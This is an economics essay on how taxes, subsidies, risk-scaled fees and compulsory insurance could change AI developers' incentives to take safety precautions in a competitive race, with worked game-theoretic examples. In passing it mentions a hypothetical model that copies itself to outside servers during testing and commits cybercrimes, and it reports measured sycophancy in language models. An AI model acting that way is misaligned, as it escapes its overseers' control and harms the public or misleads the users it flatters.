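# Taxes and subsidies that change the relative price of AI safety precautions

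## Why racing developers choose too little safety

Companies that build advanced AI divide their money, staff and computing power between releasing a more capable system sooner and making that system less likely to cause serious harm. A chip that is running safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time, and waiting two months for an outside review delays a release by two months. The relative price of safety is the speed, money or chance of winning that a developer gives up to gain one more unit of safety.

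Taxes and subsidies can change the relative price of safety precautions. A government might charge a company more when tests show that its model is dangerous, or pay part of the bill for precautions that an inspector has confirmed. Economists have long recommended such tools against pollution, since a factory that pays nothing for its smoke will produce too much of it. AI developers are in a similar position, but they are also racing one another, and much of what they hope to earn depends on finishing first. The race gives them a second reason to spend too little on safety, and a tax based only on the harm may not correct for it.

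### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B are racing to build a powerful system, and the winner earns 100. Each decides beforehand whether to take a set of precautions. A system built with them never causes a disaster, but one built without them has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the winner's prize. Precautions take time, so if only one company skips them, it wins 80 percent of the time. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

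If both developers are careful, each can expect 50. If only A skips precautions, it wins with probability 0.8 and, if it wins, keeps the prize with probability 0.8, so A can expect 64 and B can expect 20. If both skip them, each can expect 40. The table lists A's figure first.

| | B takes precautions | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| A takes precautions | 50, 50 | 20, 64 |
| A skips them | 64, 20 | 40, 40 |

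Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping precautions. If B is careful, A earns 64 by skipping them and 50 by taking them; if B is careless, the figures are 40 and 20. B faces the same payoffs, so both developers skip precautions. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would prefer to be careful together, because each would earn 10 more and the risk of disaster would vanish, but neither can bring that about by itself.

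The developers reach the worse outcome here because of the contest, the part of the race in which a developer gains only by taking winning chances from rivals. When A alone skips the precautions, its chance of winning rises by 30 percentage points and B's falls by the same amount. If each company instead won half the time whatever it did, skipping would earn 40 and taking precautions would earn 50, so both would take them without prompting.

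Even without a race, developers might take too few precautions because of the hazard externality, which is the share of the catastrophe risk created by a developer that falls on others and that the developer therefore leaves out of its decision. In the example without the contest, suppose that a disaster would also cost the public 1,000 and that precautions cost 12 in money. Taking them protects an expected 10 of the company's own winnings, so the company skips them and exposes the public to an expected loss of 100. The textbook remedy is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, which makes the payer bear harm it would otherwise impose on others. A company that owed 100 in tax for skipping the precautions would choose to spend 12 on them instead.

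### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Formal models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In this model, competitors cut precautions to improve their odds of winning, and each cut gives the others a reason to cut too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Bova, Müller and Harack, restates the model compactly. Each developer has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, which measures how fast it could build the system if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system avoids disaster. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score wins.

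The winner's payoff is its safety level *s*, because the prize is worth 1 and *s* is the chance of surviving to enjoy it. A loser gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a developer minds seeing a rival win. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as winning, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

If all the developers know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between developers. (If Δ is larger than *e*, the winner is fully safe.) If the leader picks safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about that much. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Staying behind is better only while *e* times *s* is no more than Δ, so the leader can't exceed Δ/*e* without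 being overtaken. The rival's willingness to gamble sets this limit, even if the leader cares a good deal about safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is four in five.

When μ and *e* both equal 1, the formula gives two developers a two-in-three risk of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities they might randomly have. With five developers the risk is five in six, because the gap between first and second place tends to be narrower in a larger field. Halving the enmity lowers the two-developer risk to about 42 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that telling competitors more about where they stand can raise the overall risk, so transparency alone may not make a race safer.

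The model assumes that developers choose once, that safety's only drawback for them is lost speed, and that the payoffs leave out bystanders. Later models relax some of these assumptions. For instance, Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when computing power and safety each have a price that a government can change.

### How much of the problem is the contest?

A corrective tax addresses the hazard externality, so how much it can help depends on how much of the shortfall in safety comes from that externality rather than from the contest between labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the most explicit attempt to separate the two. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one lab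 destroys what all three stand to gain.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must lower cumulative hazard for a lab to accept it. Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole race. Labs that could bind themselves to a common rule would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025, which is enough to make up for getting their money later. A racing lab would accept it only for a reduction of 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 comes from the hazard externality, since each lab counts only a third of the risk it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest.

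The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, which the labs would choose if they could choose together, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Removing only the contest lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent. Removing only the hazard externality, so that each lab counts all the danger its own research adds, lowers it to 33 percent. A well-set corrective tax would achieve something close to this last case. On these numbers, the tax would more than halve the risk but leave it over five times as high as under the common rule.

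These figures should not be given too much weight. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest at the level that would make racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so the 0.075 is the value that makes the model match an assumed speed. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the contest's share of the extra danger from racing falls from 65 percent to 44 percent (both figures average over the order in which the two forces are removed). Gan also counts only the labs' own losses. Including everyone else's would make the hazard externality larger, perhaps much larger.

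One lab cannot reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. When a single lab in the model slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve.

### Dearer AI or cheaper safety

Governments can respond with two kinds of policy. One makes all AI development more expensive, for example through a tax on chips or a licence fee for every developer. The other changes the cost of safety relative to speed.

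In the race between A and B, a flat fee of 10 on each company lowers every number in the table by 10. Skipping precautions still earns 14 more than taking them against a careful rival and 20 more against a careless one, so both companies skip them. A 20 percent tax on the winner's earnings shrinks those margins but does not reverse them. A charge of 25 on skipping alone does reverse them. Against a careful rival, skipping then earns 39 and care earns 50, while against a careless rival, skipping earns 15 and care earns 20. Both companies therefore take the precautions, and neither pays the charge. A payment of 25 for verified precautions would have the same effect on their choices, but the government would have to pay both companies.

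The size of the charge matters. With a charge of 17, each company would be careful if it expected the other to be careful, and would skip precautions if it expected the other to skip them. Both outcomes are then equilibria, and the charge alone does not determine which one occurs.

The same distinction applies in the Armstrong model. Bova and colleagues used it to study a Windfall Clause, a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If developers place no value on the causes that receive the money, their formula implies that the pledge does not change safety, because it makes winning and losing less attractive in the same proportion. If they value those causes as highly as their own profits, a pledge of half the prize halves the effective enmity and doubles the winner's safety level, up to full safety. A levy on AI profits might therefore make a race safer, but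 only if the losers value what the money is spent on.

Making AI more expensive can also improve safety by reducing the number of competitors. In the two-company race, a fee of 45 would cause both companies to lose money if both stayed in and skipped precautions. If one left, the other would have no rival to outrun. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled how the number of firms affects safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. They also found that taxing or restricting those resources does not always help, because when there are few firms, giving them more resources can let them invest in safety as well as new capability. A general tax on AI may therefore increase or reduce safety, and the direction can depend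 on how many companies are racing.

Three instruments act on the relative price directly:

- A risk-scaled tax rises with a developer's measured probability of causing serious harm.
- A safety subsidy is a payment or tax credit for precautions that someone other than the developer has verified.
- A skipped-step levy is a fixed charge that falls due when a developer omits a specified safety step, and legislators have already written fines of roughly this shape into some AI laws.

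Each of them needs an outsider who can tell what a company has done, or how dangerous its model is.

### The White House accord

American policy has begun to provide for such outsiders, but no money depends on what they find. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks among others. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the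 board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Gan points out that the text sets no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop AI. The accord suggests only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

More detail has followed, still on a voluntary basis. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told the labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, which are set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each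 company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In Congress, members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

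Neither the accord nor the December deadlines include a tax or subsidy, so a signatory that skips a step owes nothing. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could lower risk by getting labs to put more effort into safety. But even if every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Writing the four layers into law would still leave each lab free to choose its own speed. A government could base a tax or credit on the audit results, but it would first have to secure access to them, because the accord does not require companies to make them public.

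## How separate prices for safety and speed change the equilibrium

In the two-company race, a developer either took the precautions or skipped them, so a charge either changed its choice or did nothing. Real developers also choose amounts. They decide how much computing power to put into safety and how much into performance, which is how capable a system is and therefore how likely it is to win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of that decision. Computing power, or compute, is the only thing the developers in it buy, and a government can change what it costs. (The "safety tax" in the paper's subtitle is the performance that a developer gives up to be safe. It is not a levy.)

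### The model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager

Each developer buys an amount *X*ₚ of compute for performance and an amount *X*ₛ for safety. Its performance is

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

where *B* is the developer's productivity and β is the percentage by which performance rises when performance compute rises by 1 percent. With β = 0.5, a developer must quadruple its compute to double its performance. The authors chose this form because the measured performance of neural networks tends to follow power laws of this kind. They gave safety a similar form, though they had much less evidence for it:

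*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

*A* and α play the same roles for safety as *B* and β do for performance. The last factor is the safety–performance tradeoff. When performance rises by 1 percent and safety compute stays the same, safety falls by θ percent, because a more capable system is harder to make safe. If θ is 0, performance does not affect safety. The model also allows θ to be negative, which might describe a market such as self-driving cars, where buyers want only vehicles that are both safe and capable.

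The number *s* is the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so the probability that it causes none is *s*/(1 + *s*). If *s* = 9, the odds are nine to one and the probability is 90 percent. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race. The probability that no developer does, σ, is therefore the product of the individual probabilities. For two developers with *s* = 9, σ is 81 percent.

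A developer's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of total performance. If its performance is 3 and its only rival's is 1, it wins three times in four. This is gentler than the Armstrong model, where the highest score always wins. The winner receives a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and the losers receive nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *d*. With compute at a price of *r* per unit, a developer's expected payoff is

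*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

The contest enters this payoff through *q*. The hazard externality arises because a developer counts only its own prize and its own *d*, not harm to the public.

The developers choose at the same time, and each knows the others' characteristics. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model with algebra, so they searched for equilibria by computer. Their program starts from a guess and finds each developer's best reply to the others' last choices. It repeats this until the choices stop changing.

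### One price for all compute

The paper's Claim 1 concerns identical developers who all pay the same price for compute, whatever they use it for. Raising that price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β.

The reason becomes clearer when the two production equations are combined:

*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) · *X*ₛ^α · *X*ₚ^(−θβ)

If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the factor is 1.19, so a larger budget makes the system safer and a higher compute price makes it more dangerous. With θ = 1.5, the factor is 0.84. A higher compute price then makes the system safer, because extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety compute removes. When α = β, the effect reverses at θ = 1.

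This argument assumes that developers scale both uses up or down together, but in equilibrium they may change the split. Jensen and colleagues did not prove the claim. They solved the model at a finite set of parameter values, concentrating on those they found most plausible, and the claim held at every one. They tested the paper's other three claims, which are about subsidising one developer and not its rivals, in the same way. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results.

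There is only a little evidence on whether θ exceeds α/β for real AI systems. To hold *s* constant as performance compute grows, a developer must increase safety compute in proportion to *X*ₚ^(θβ/α). Claim 1 requires this exponent to be greater than 1, so that safety needs an ever larger share of the budget. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) estimates similar exponents. One estimate uses published data on adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model and then train it on the attacks. The models were small text classifiers of eight sizes, with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to hold the attackers' success rate to 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The original training compute grew in direct proportion to size, so a model ten times larger took ten times as much compute to train but only about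 four times as much to defend.

Canale also ran a pilot on a family of language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers barely changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). The exponent was 0.48 for risky stated dispositions and 0.89 for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, though the sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to tell whether the exponent is above or below 1.

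Canale does not connect these measurements to the Jensen model. If they apply to it, they suggest that a general rise in compute prices would make AI less safe. I would not put much weight on that, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. In the classifier data, the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably biases the exponent downward. In the pilot, the exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models. The result also depends on the training method, since no model of any size reached the target with a weaker form of adversarial training.

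*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which the effect of extra resources on risk changes sign at a critical market size. Beyond that size, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) has negative expected value for them. The sign depends on how many firms are racing, while in the Jensen model it depends on how fast safety becomes more expensive.

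Jensen's own summary of the 2023 paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that payments or taxes tied to what developers do, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are "probably much better" than changing compute prices.

### Two prices

The simplest way to tie the price to conduct is to charge *r*ₛ for a unit of safety compute and *r*ₚ for a unit of performance compute. Jensen and colleagues did not take this step, but their equations allow it. A developer's payoff becomes

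*u* = σ(*q* + *d*) − *d* − *r*ₛ*X*ₛ − *r*ₚ*X*ₚ

A developer will keep buying each kind of compute until 1 percent more of it costs as much as it brings in.

Take safety first. One percent more safety compute raises *s* by α percent. A 1 percent rise in *s* raises σ by only 1/(1 + *s*) percent, since a developer that is already safe has little danger left to remove. What the developer has riding on σ is its expected prize plus the disaster cost it would avoid, *q* + *d*. A 1 percent rise in *s* is therefore worth 1 percent of *k*, where *k* = σ(*q* + *d*)/(1 + *s*). Setting cost equal to benefit gives the first condition:

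*r*ₛ*X*ₛ = α*k*

Performance has two effects. A 1 percent rise in *p* raises the chance of winning by *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points, which takes a developer in an even two-way race from 50 to 50.25 percent. That is worth 1 percent of σ*q*(1 − *q*). It also lowers *s* by θ percent, at a cost of 1 percent of θ*k*. Since 1 percent more performance compute raises *p* by β percent, the second condition is

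*r*ₚ*X*ₚ = β[σ*q*(1 − *q*) − θ*k*]

With *n* identical developers, *q* is 1/*n*. The left side of each condition is what a developer spends on that kind of compute. If *m* stands for the right side of the second condition, the combined safety equation becomes

*s* = (*A*/*B*^θ) · (α*k*/*r*ₛ)^α · (*r*ₚ/*m*)^(θβ)

If the odds of winning and of disaster stay fixed, so that *k* and *m* do not change, a 1 percent cut in *r*ₛ raises *s* by α percent, because developers buy more safety compute. With the odds still fixed, a 1 percent rise in *r*ₚ raises *s* by θβ percent, because developers build less capable systems, which are easier to keep safe.

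A uniform 1 percent price rise makes performance compute more expensive, which raises *s* by θβ percent, and makes safety compute more expensive, which lowers *s* by α percent. The net effect, θβ − α percent, is positive exactly when θ > α/β, which is why Claim 1 has a threshold. A regulator that can change the two prices separately can avoid the threshold by taxing performance compute and subsidising safety compute, because both raise *s* whenever θ is positive. A 1 percent tax on performance compute raises *s* more than a 1 percent subsidy for safety compute when θ is above the threshold, and less when θ is below it.

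In fact, the odds change. As developers become safer, they gain less from further safety, so *k* falls. The prize is also more likely to survive, which makes winning more attractive and increases spending on performance. These responses weaken the effects of both price changes by the same proportion, but cannot reverse them as long as θ is not negative and *s* is at least the number of developers. In a race between two developers, the condition on *s* means odds of two to one or better. Within that range, the two conditions also establish Claim 1 without a computer search.

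If θ = 0, *r*ₚ drops out of the safety equation, so taxing performance does not affect safety. The tax makes systems less capable, but identical developers all cut back by the same proportion, so each keeps its chance of winning and has as much reason to be safe as before. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an earlier blog post by Jensen, similarly shows that when θ = 0 and developers become more productive at performance, performance rises and safety does not change. The case for taxing speed in this model therefore depends on more capable systems being harder to make safe, while a subsidy for safety compute works whether or not they are.

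The two percentages also stay the same in the paper's alternative version, where only the winner can cause a disaster. For identical developers, σ then becomes the winner's own *s*/(1 + *s*), and *q* + *d* in the formula for *k* becomes *q*(1 + *d*). Each developer has less at stake in its own safety, since its carelessness matters only if it wins, but the prices enter the equations in the same way.

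### A worked example

The figures below illustrate the model and are not findings of the paper. They come from solving the two conditions for two identical developers competing for a prize of 1, with α = β = θ = 0.5, *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *d* = 1. Both prices start at 0.1.

| Prices | Safety compute per developer | Performance compute per developer | Each developer's odds, *s* | Chance of disaster |
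|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: both 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 8.7 | 19.6% |
| Both doubled | 0.34 | 0.32 | 7.7 | 21.6% |
| Only *r*ₚ doubled | 0.58 | 0.37 | 9.7 | 17.8% |
| Only *r*ₛ halved | 1.06 | 0.78 | 10.9 | 16.1% |
| *r*ₛ halved and *r*ₚ doubled | 0.97 | 0.41 | 12.3 | 14.5% |

The first row can be checked by hand. With *s* = 8.66, each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability 0.896, so σ is 0.804. Each has *q* + *d* = 1.5 at stake, so *k* is 0.804 × 1.5/9.66 = 0.125. The first condition sets safety spending at half of *k*, or 0.062, which buys 0.62 units at a price of 0.1. In the second condition, the contest is worth 0.804 × 0.25 = 0.201 and the safety cost of performance is 0.062. Half the difference is 0.069, which buys 0.69 units.

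Doubling both prices roughly halves both kinds of compute. The cut in safety compute raises the chance of disaster more than the cut in performance compute lowers it, as Claim 1 predicts when θ is below 1, so the chance rises by two percentage points overall. Doubling only the price of performance compute, which a regulator could do if it were able to tax that use separately, lowers the chance by about two percentage points.

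The subsidy has a larger effect than the tax in this example because α is 0.5 and θβ is only 0.25. At fixed odds, halving *r*ₛ would raise *s* by 41 percent, but *s* actually rises by 26 percent. Doubling *r*ₚ would raise *s* by 19 percent at fixed odds, but it actually rises by 12 percent. In each case, the actual effect is about two thirds of the direct effect, measured in logarithms. Part of the shortfall under the subsidy comes from offsetting, in which developers respond to cheaper safety by going faster. They buy 13 percent more performance compute than at baseline.

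The combined policy cuts the chance of disaster by about a quarter. It also costs the government little, if the true cost of supplying compute is 0.1. The subsidy alone would cost 0.053 per developer, or about 5 percent of the prize. When the government also taxes performance compute, the subsidy costs 0.048 and the tax raises 0.041, so the net cost is less than 1 percent of the prize.

Larger reductions in risk take much larger price changes. To halve the chance of disaster, the government would have to pay about 90 percent of the price of safety compute if it used only the subsidy, or raise the price of performance compute more than a hundredfold if it used only the tax. These numbers depend on arbitrary parameter values, but the gap between them follows from the exponents. Wherever θβ is half of α, the factor by which the tax must raise the price is the square of the factor by which the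 subsidy must cut it, so a tenfold cut corresponds to a hundredfold rise.

Raising θ to 1.5 with everything else unchanged reverses the effect of a uniform price rise, so that doubling both prices lowers the chance of disaster from 13.5 to 12.7 percent. Risk levels are not comparable across values of θ. The starting risk is lower than before only because performance in this example is below 1, and raising it to a more negative power gives a larger number. If θ stays at 0.5 but only the winner can cause a disaster, halving *r*ₛ and doubling *r*ₚ lowers the chance from 11.7 to 8.6 percent.

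### What the result assumes

The derivation treats the developers as identical, so a price change never alters who is ahead. If one developer is more productive than another, the same tax can widen or narrow its lead, which changes how much reason each has to cut corners.

The model also fixes the number of developers, so no one can enter or leave. Jensen and colleagues warn that it is therefore likely to describe poorly any situation in which a developer would prefer not to produce at all. In another post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen explains that a developer in this model always gains from buying at least a little performance, since even a small share of the total gives it some chance of the prize. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a developer that knows it can't win gives up and poses no danger. In the worked example, a developer would do better to stay anyway.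 At the baseline prices, its expected payoff is 0.07 if it stays and -0.10 if it leaves and its rival changes nothing, because it would still risk a disaster caused by its rival but have no chance at the prize.

In practice, a heavy tax on performance compute might still drive some companies out of the market, and a generous safety subsidy might attract new ones. Gan found that more labs make each lab race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, each lab may do less research as the field grows, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated. Either way, exits caused by a tax could lower risk by more than the two-price model predicts, and entry caused by a subsidy could cancel part of the subsidy's benefit.

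The most demanding assumption is that a regulator can tell safety compute from performance compute. Both run on the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" to illustrate how easily a lab can move it between uses. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to see whether an experiment is for safety or capability, and some experiments serve both. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project expects that most research will be a mixture, and that a regulator who knows less than the company will find it very difficult to draw the line.

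Overlap between safety and performance weakens the subsidy even when nobody cheats. Suppose 1 percent more safety compute also raises performance by ε percent. A 1 percent cut in the price of safety compute then raises *s* by α − θε percent at fixed odds, instead of α percent. With α and θ at 0.5 and ε at 0.2, the subsidy loses a fifth of its direct effect.

A price gap also gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Under the combined policy in the example, performance compute costs 0.2 a unit and safety compute costs 0.05, so a company would cut the cost of each unit it reclassified by three quarters.

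To avoid the problem of classification, AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would mainly need to check that it had published the work. The minimum would start at around 5 percent of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and could later rise to about 25 percent. The proposal is a quota, but a government could similarly set a lower price for compute used in published research. However, companies may keep their most advanced code and methods out of experiments they have to disclose, and may then learn less from the safety research about the systems they build.

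## Taxes scaled to measured risk

A government that cannot tell compute used for safety from compute used for performance could tax risk instead. Under a risk-scaled tax, an assessor estimates the probability that a developer will cause a disaster, and the developer pays that probability times a fixed rate. At a rate of $100 billion, a developer with a measured risk of 0.3 percent would owe $300 million. If the developer lowered its measured risk to 0.2 percent, it would save $100 million, and the government would not need to know how the developer had used its chips.

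### Who measures the risk, and when

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a fee scaled to risk. Any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power would pay the government for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large for private insurers. A government agency would assign a cost to each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would provide the probabilities. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

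Nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that has not happened, so Trout would pay the experts by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn the most. An expert who believes most of the others are honest does best by being honest too. Developers still have a reason to understate the risk, because they pay the fee. Trout would therefore fill most of the panel with independent experts, and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

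This method rewards experts for saying what they believe, even if they all share the same mistake. The result also depends on the question they are asked. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. A fee based only on that would rise with compute, whatever precautions a company took. Trout criticises the American indemnity fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds. Regulators multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully.

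For a tax to reward precautions, an assessor has to measure them. The assessor could test a model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a pathogen. It could also test the safeguards, for example by timing how long outside experts take to get past them. A third party could then combine these results with evidence about the company's security and internal controls to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The external auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord might do some of this work, although estimating a probability requires much more than checking controls.

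Before training, an assessor can examine only a company's plans. It can test the finished model before release, but the model may already have caused harm by then. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. A government could therefore collect the tax in stages, with payments before training, at release and for each year of use. Some of the revenue could pay for the assessors. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists funding regulators as one purpose of AI taxes and measurement as one difficulty with them.

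### Adding the tax to the race model

Jensen and colleagues did not study a tax on risk, but it is easy to add to their model. A developer with safety odds *s* causes a disaster with probability 1/(1 + *s*). If it pays a tax at rate *t* on that probability, its payoff in the main version of the model is

*u* = σ(*q* + *d*) − *d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ) − *t*/(1 + *s*)

A 1 percent rise in *s* was worth 1 percent of *k* before the tax. It now also reduces the tax bill, so *k* becomes

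*k*′ = *k* + *t* · *s*/(1 + *s*)²

The two spending conditions keep the same form, with *k*′ in place of *k*.

The tax raises spending on safety and, if θ is positive, lowers spending on performance, because a developer can reduce its tax by adding safety or by building a less capable system. The condition for performance still includes the gain from taking winning chances from a rival, σ*q*(1 − *q*).

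The table uses the same illustrative values as the earlier worked example, with compute priced at 0.1 for both uses and a tax rate of 1, equal to the prize. It also shows what happens if the assessment detects only part of the risk.

| What changes the measured risk | Safety compute per developer | Performance compute per developer | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.62 | 0.69 | 19.6% |
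| Both safety and performance | 0.91 | 0.59 | 16.1% |
| Safety compute only | 0.95 | 0.77 | 16.8% |
| Performance compute only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 18.6% |

With an accurate assessment, each developer buys almost 50 percent more safety compute and about one-seventh less performance compute. Its odds of causing no disaster rise from 8.7 to 1 to 10.9 to 1, so its risk is 8.4 percent and it pays 8.4 percent of the prize in tax. The overall chance of disaster falls to 16.1 percent. Halving the price of safety compute had the same effect on that chance in the earlier example, but developers there bought more performance compute.

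In the third row, the assessor tests how well a company's safeguards would protect a typical model, and so misses the extra danger of a more capable one. Developers then increase both kinds of compute. In the fourth row, the assessor tests capabilities and assumes typical safeguards, so developers limit performance but have no new reason to spend on safety. This tax achieves less than a third of the full reduction in risk.

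The right tax rate depends on the harm to the public and on how much a developer gains by winning, so it won't necessarily equal the prize (see the next section).

### Paying before an accident

Courts can already make companies pay for harm after it happens, which gives them some reason to be careful. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School set out the standard analysis in the 1980s.

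Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $0.5 billion, since it can't lose more than $50 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would spare the public an expected $5 billion but save the company only $0.25 billion in expected damages, so the company would skip it. Under a tax of $1 trillion times the measured risk, the same precaution would cut the company's tax bill from $10 billion to $5 billion.

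Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, found that fines after a leak did not give small firms with underground fuel tanks enough reason to prevent one, because the firms could escape the cost by declaring bankruptcy. Insurance could solve this problem. The threat of damages would not deter anyone from risking a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to collect them.

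Compulsory insurance also makes companies pay in advance, and premiums based on each company's risk work much like a risk-scaled tax. Insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, so they have a stronger reason than a tax office to measure it accurately. They also compensate victims. However, insured companies bear less of the cost of an accident, so they may become less careful (moral hazard). Insurers can also cover only limited losses, which Trout's 2025 paper puts at about $20 billion at most for one company. A tax can be based on disasters of any size, although the company must still be able to afford it.

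### Insurance for frontier AI companies

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. This can happen only if something is already making companies too careless. Trout expected the main cause at frontier AI companies to be their inability to pay for a disaster. Based on figures available in mid-2025, a $20 billion claim would not have bankrupted Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, though it might have bankrupted many start-ups. Trout concluded that the race for market share was at least as important, along with overconfident founders and safety research that benefits rivals who did not pay for it. That conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure, because a disaster costing trillions of dollars could bankrupt any of these companies.

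An insurer could weaken the pressure to race because it gains nothing when a customer beats a rival. If one insurer covered all the leading developers, it could also pay for research that helped them all. Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little of this. If the law required many AI businesses to buy around $100 million of general cover, for example, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, and the largest companies would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent.

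Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong, independent insurer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects nobody to offer cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers pool the risk if the developers did not.

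Even then, the insurer might not be able to tell which developers are more careful. Trout acknowledges that premiums may depend mainly on things easy to check, such as the size of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. Such premiums could limit how much AI a company deploys without making it more careful, much like the tax on performance compute alone in the table. Insurers can partly make up for this by requiring specific precautions before they offer cover, as some cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

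### Evidence from risk-based premiums

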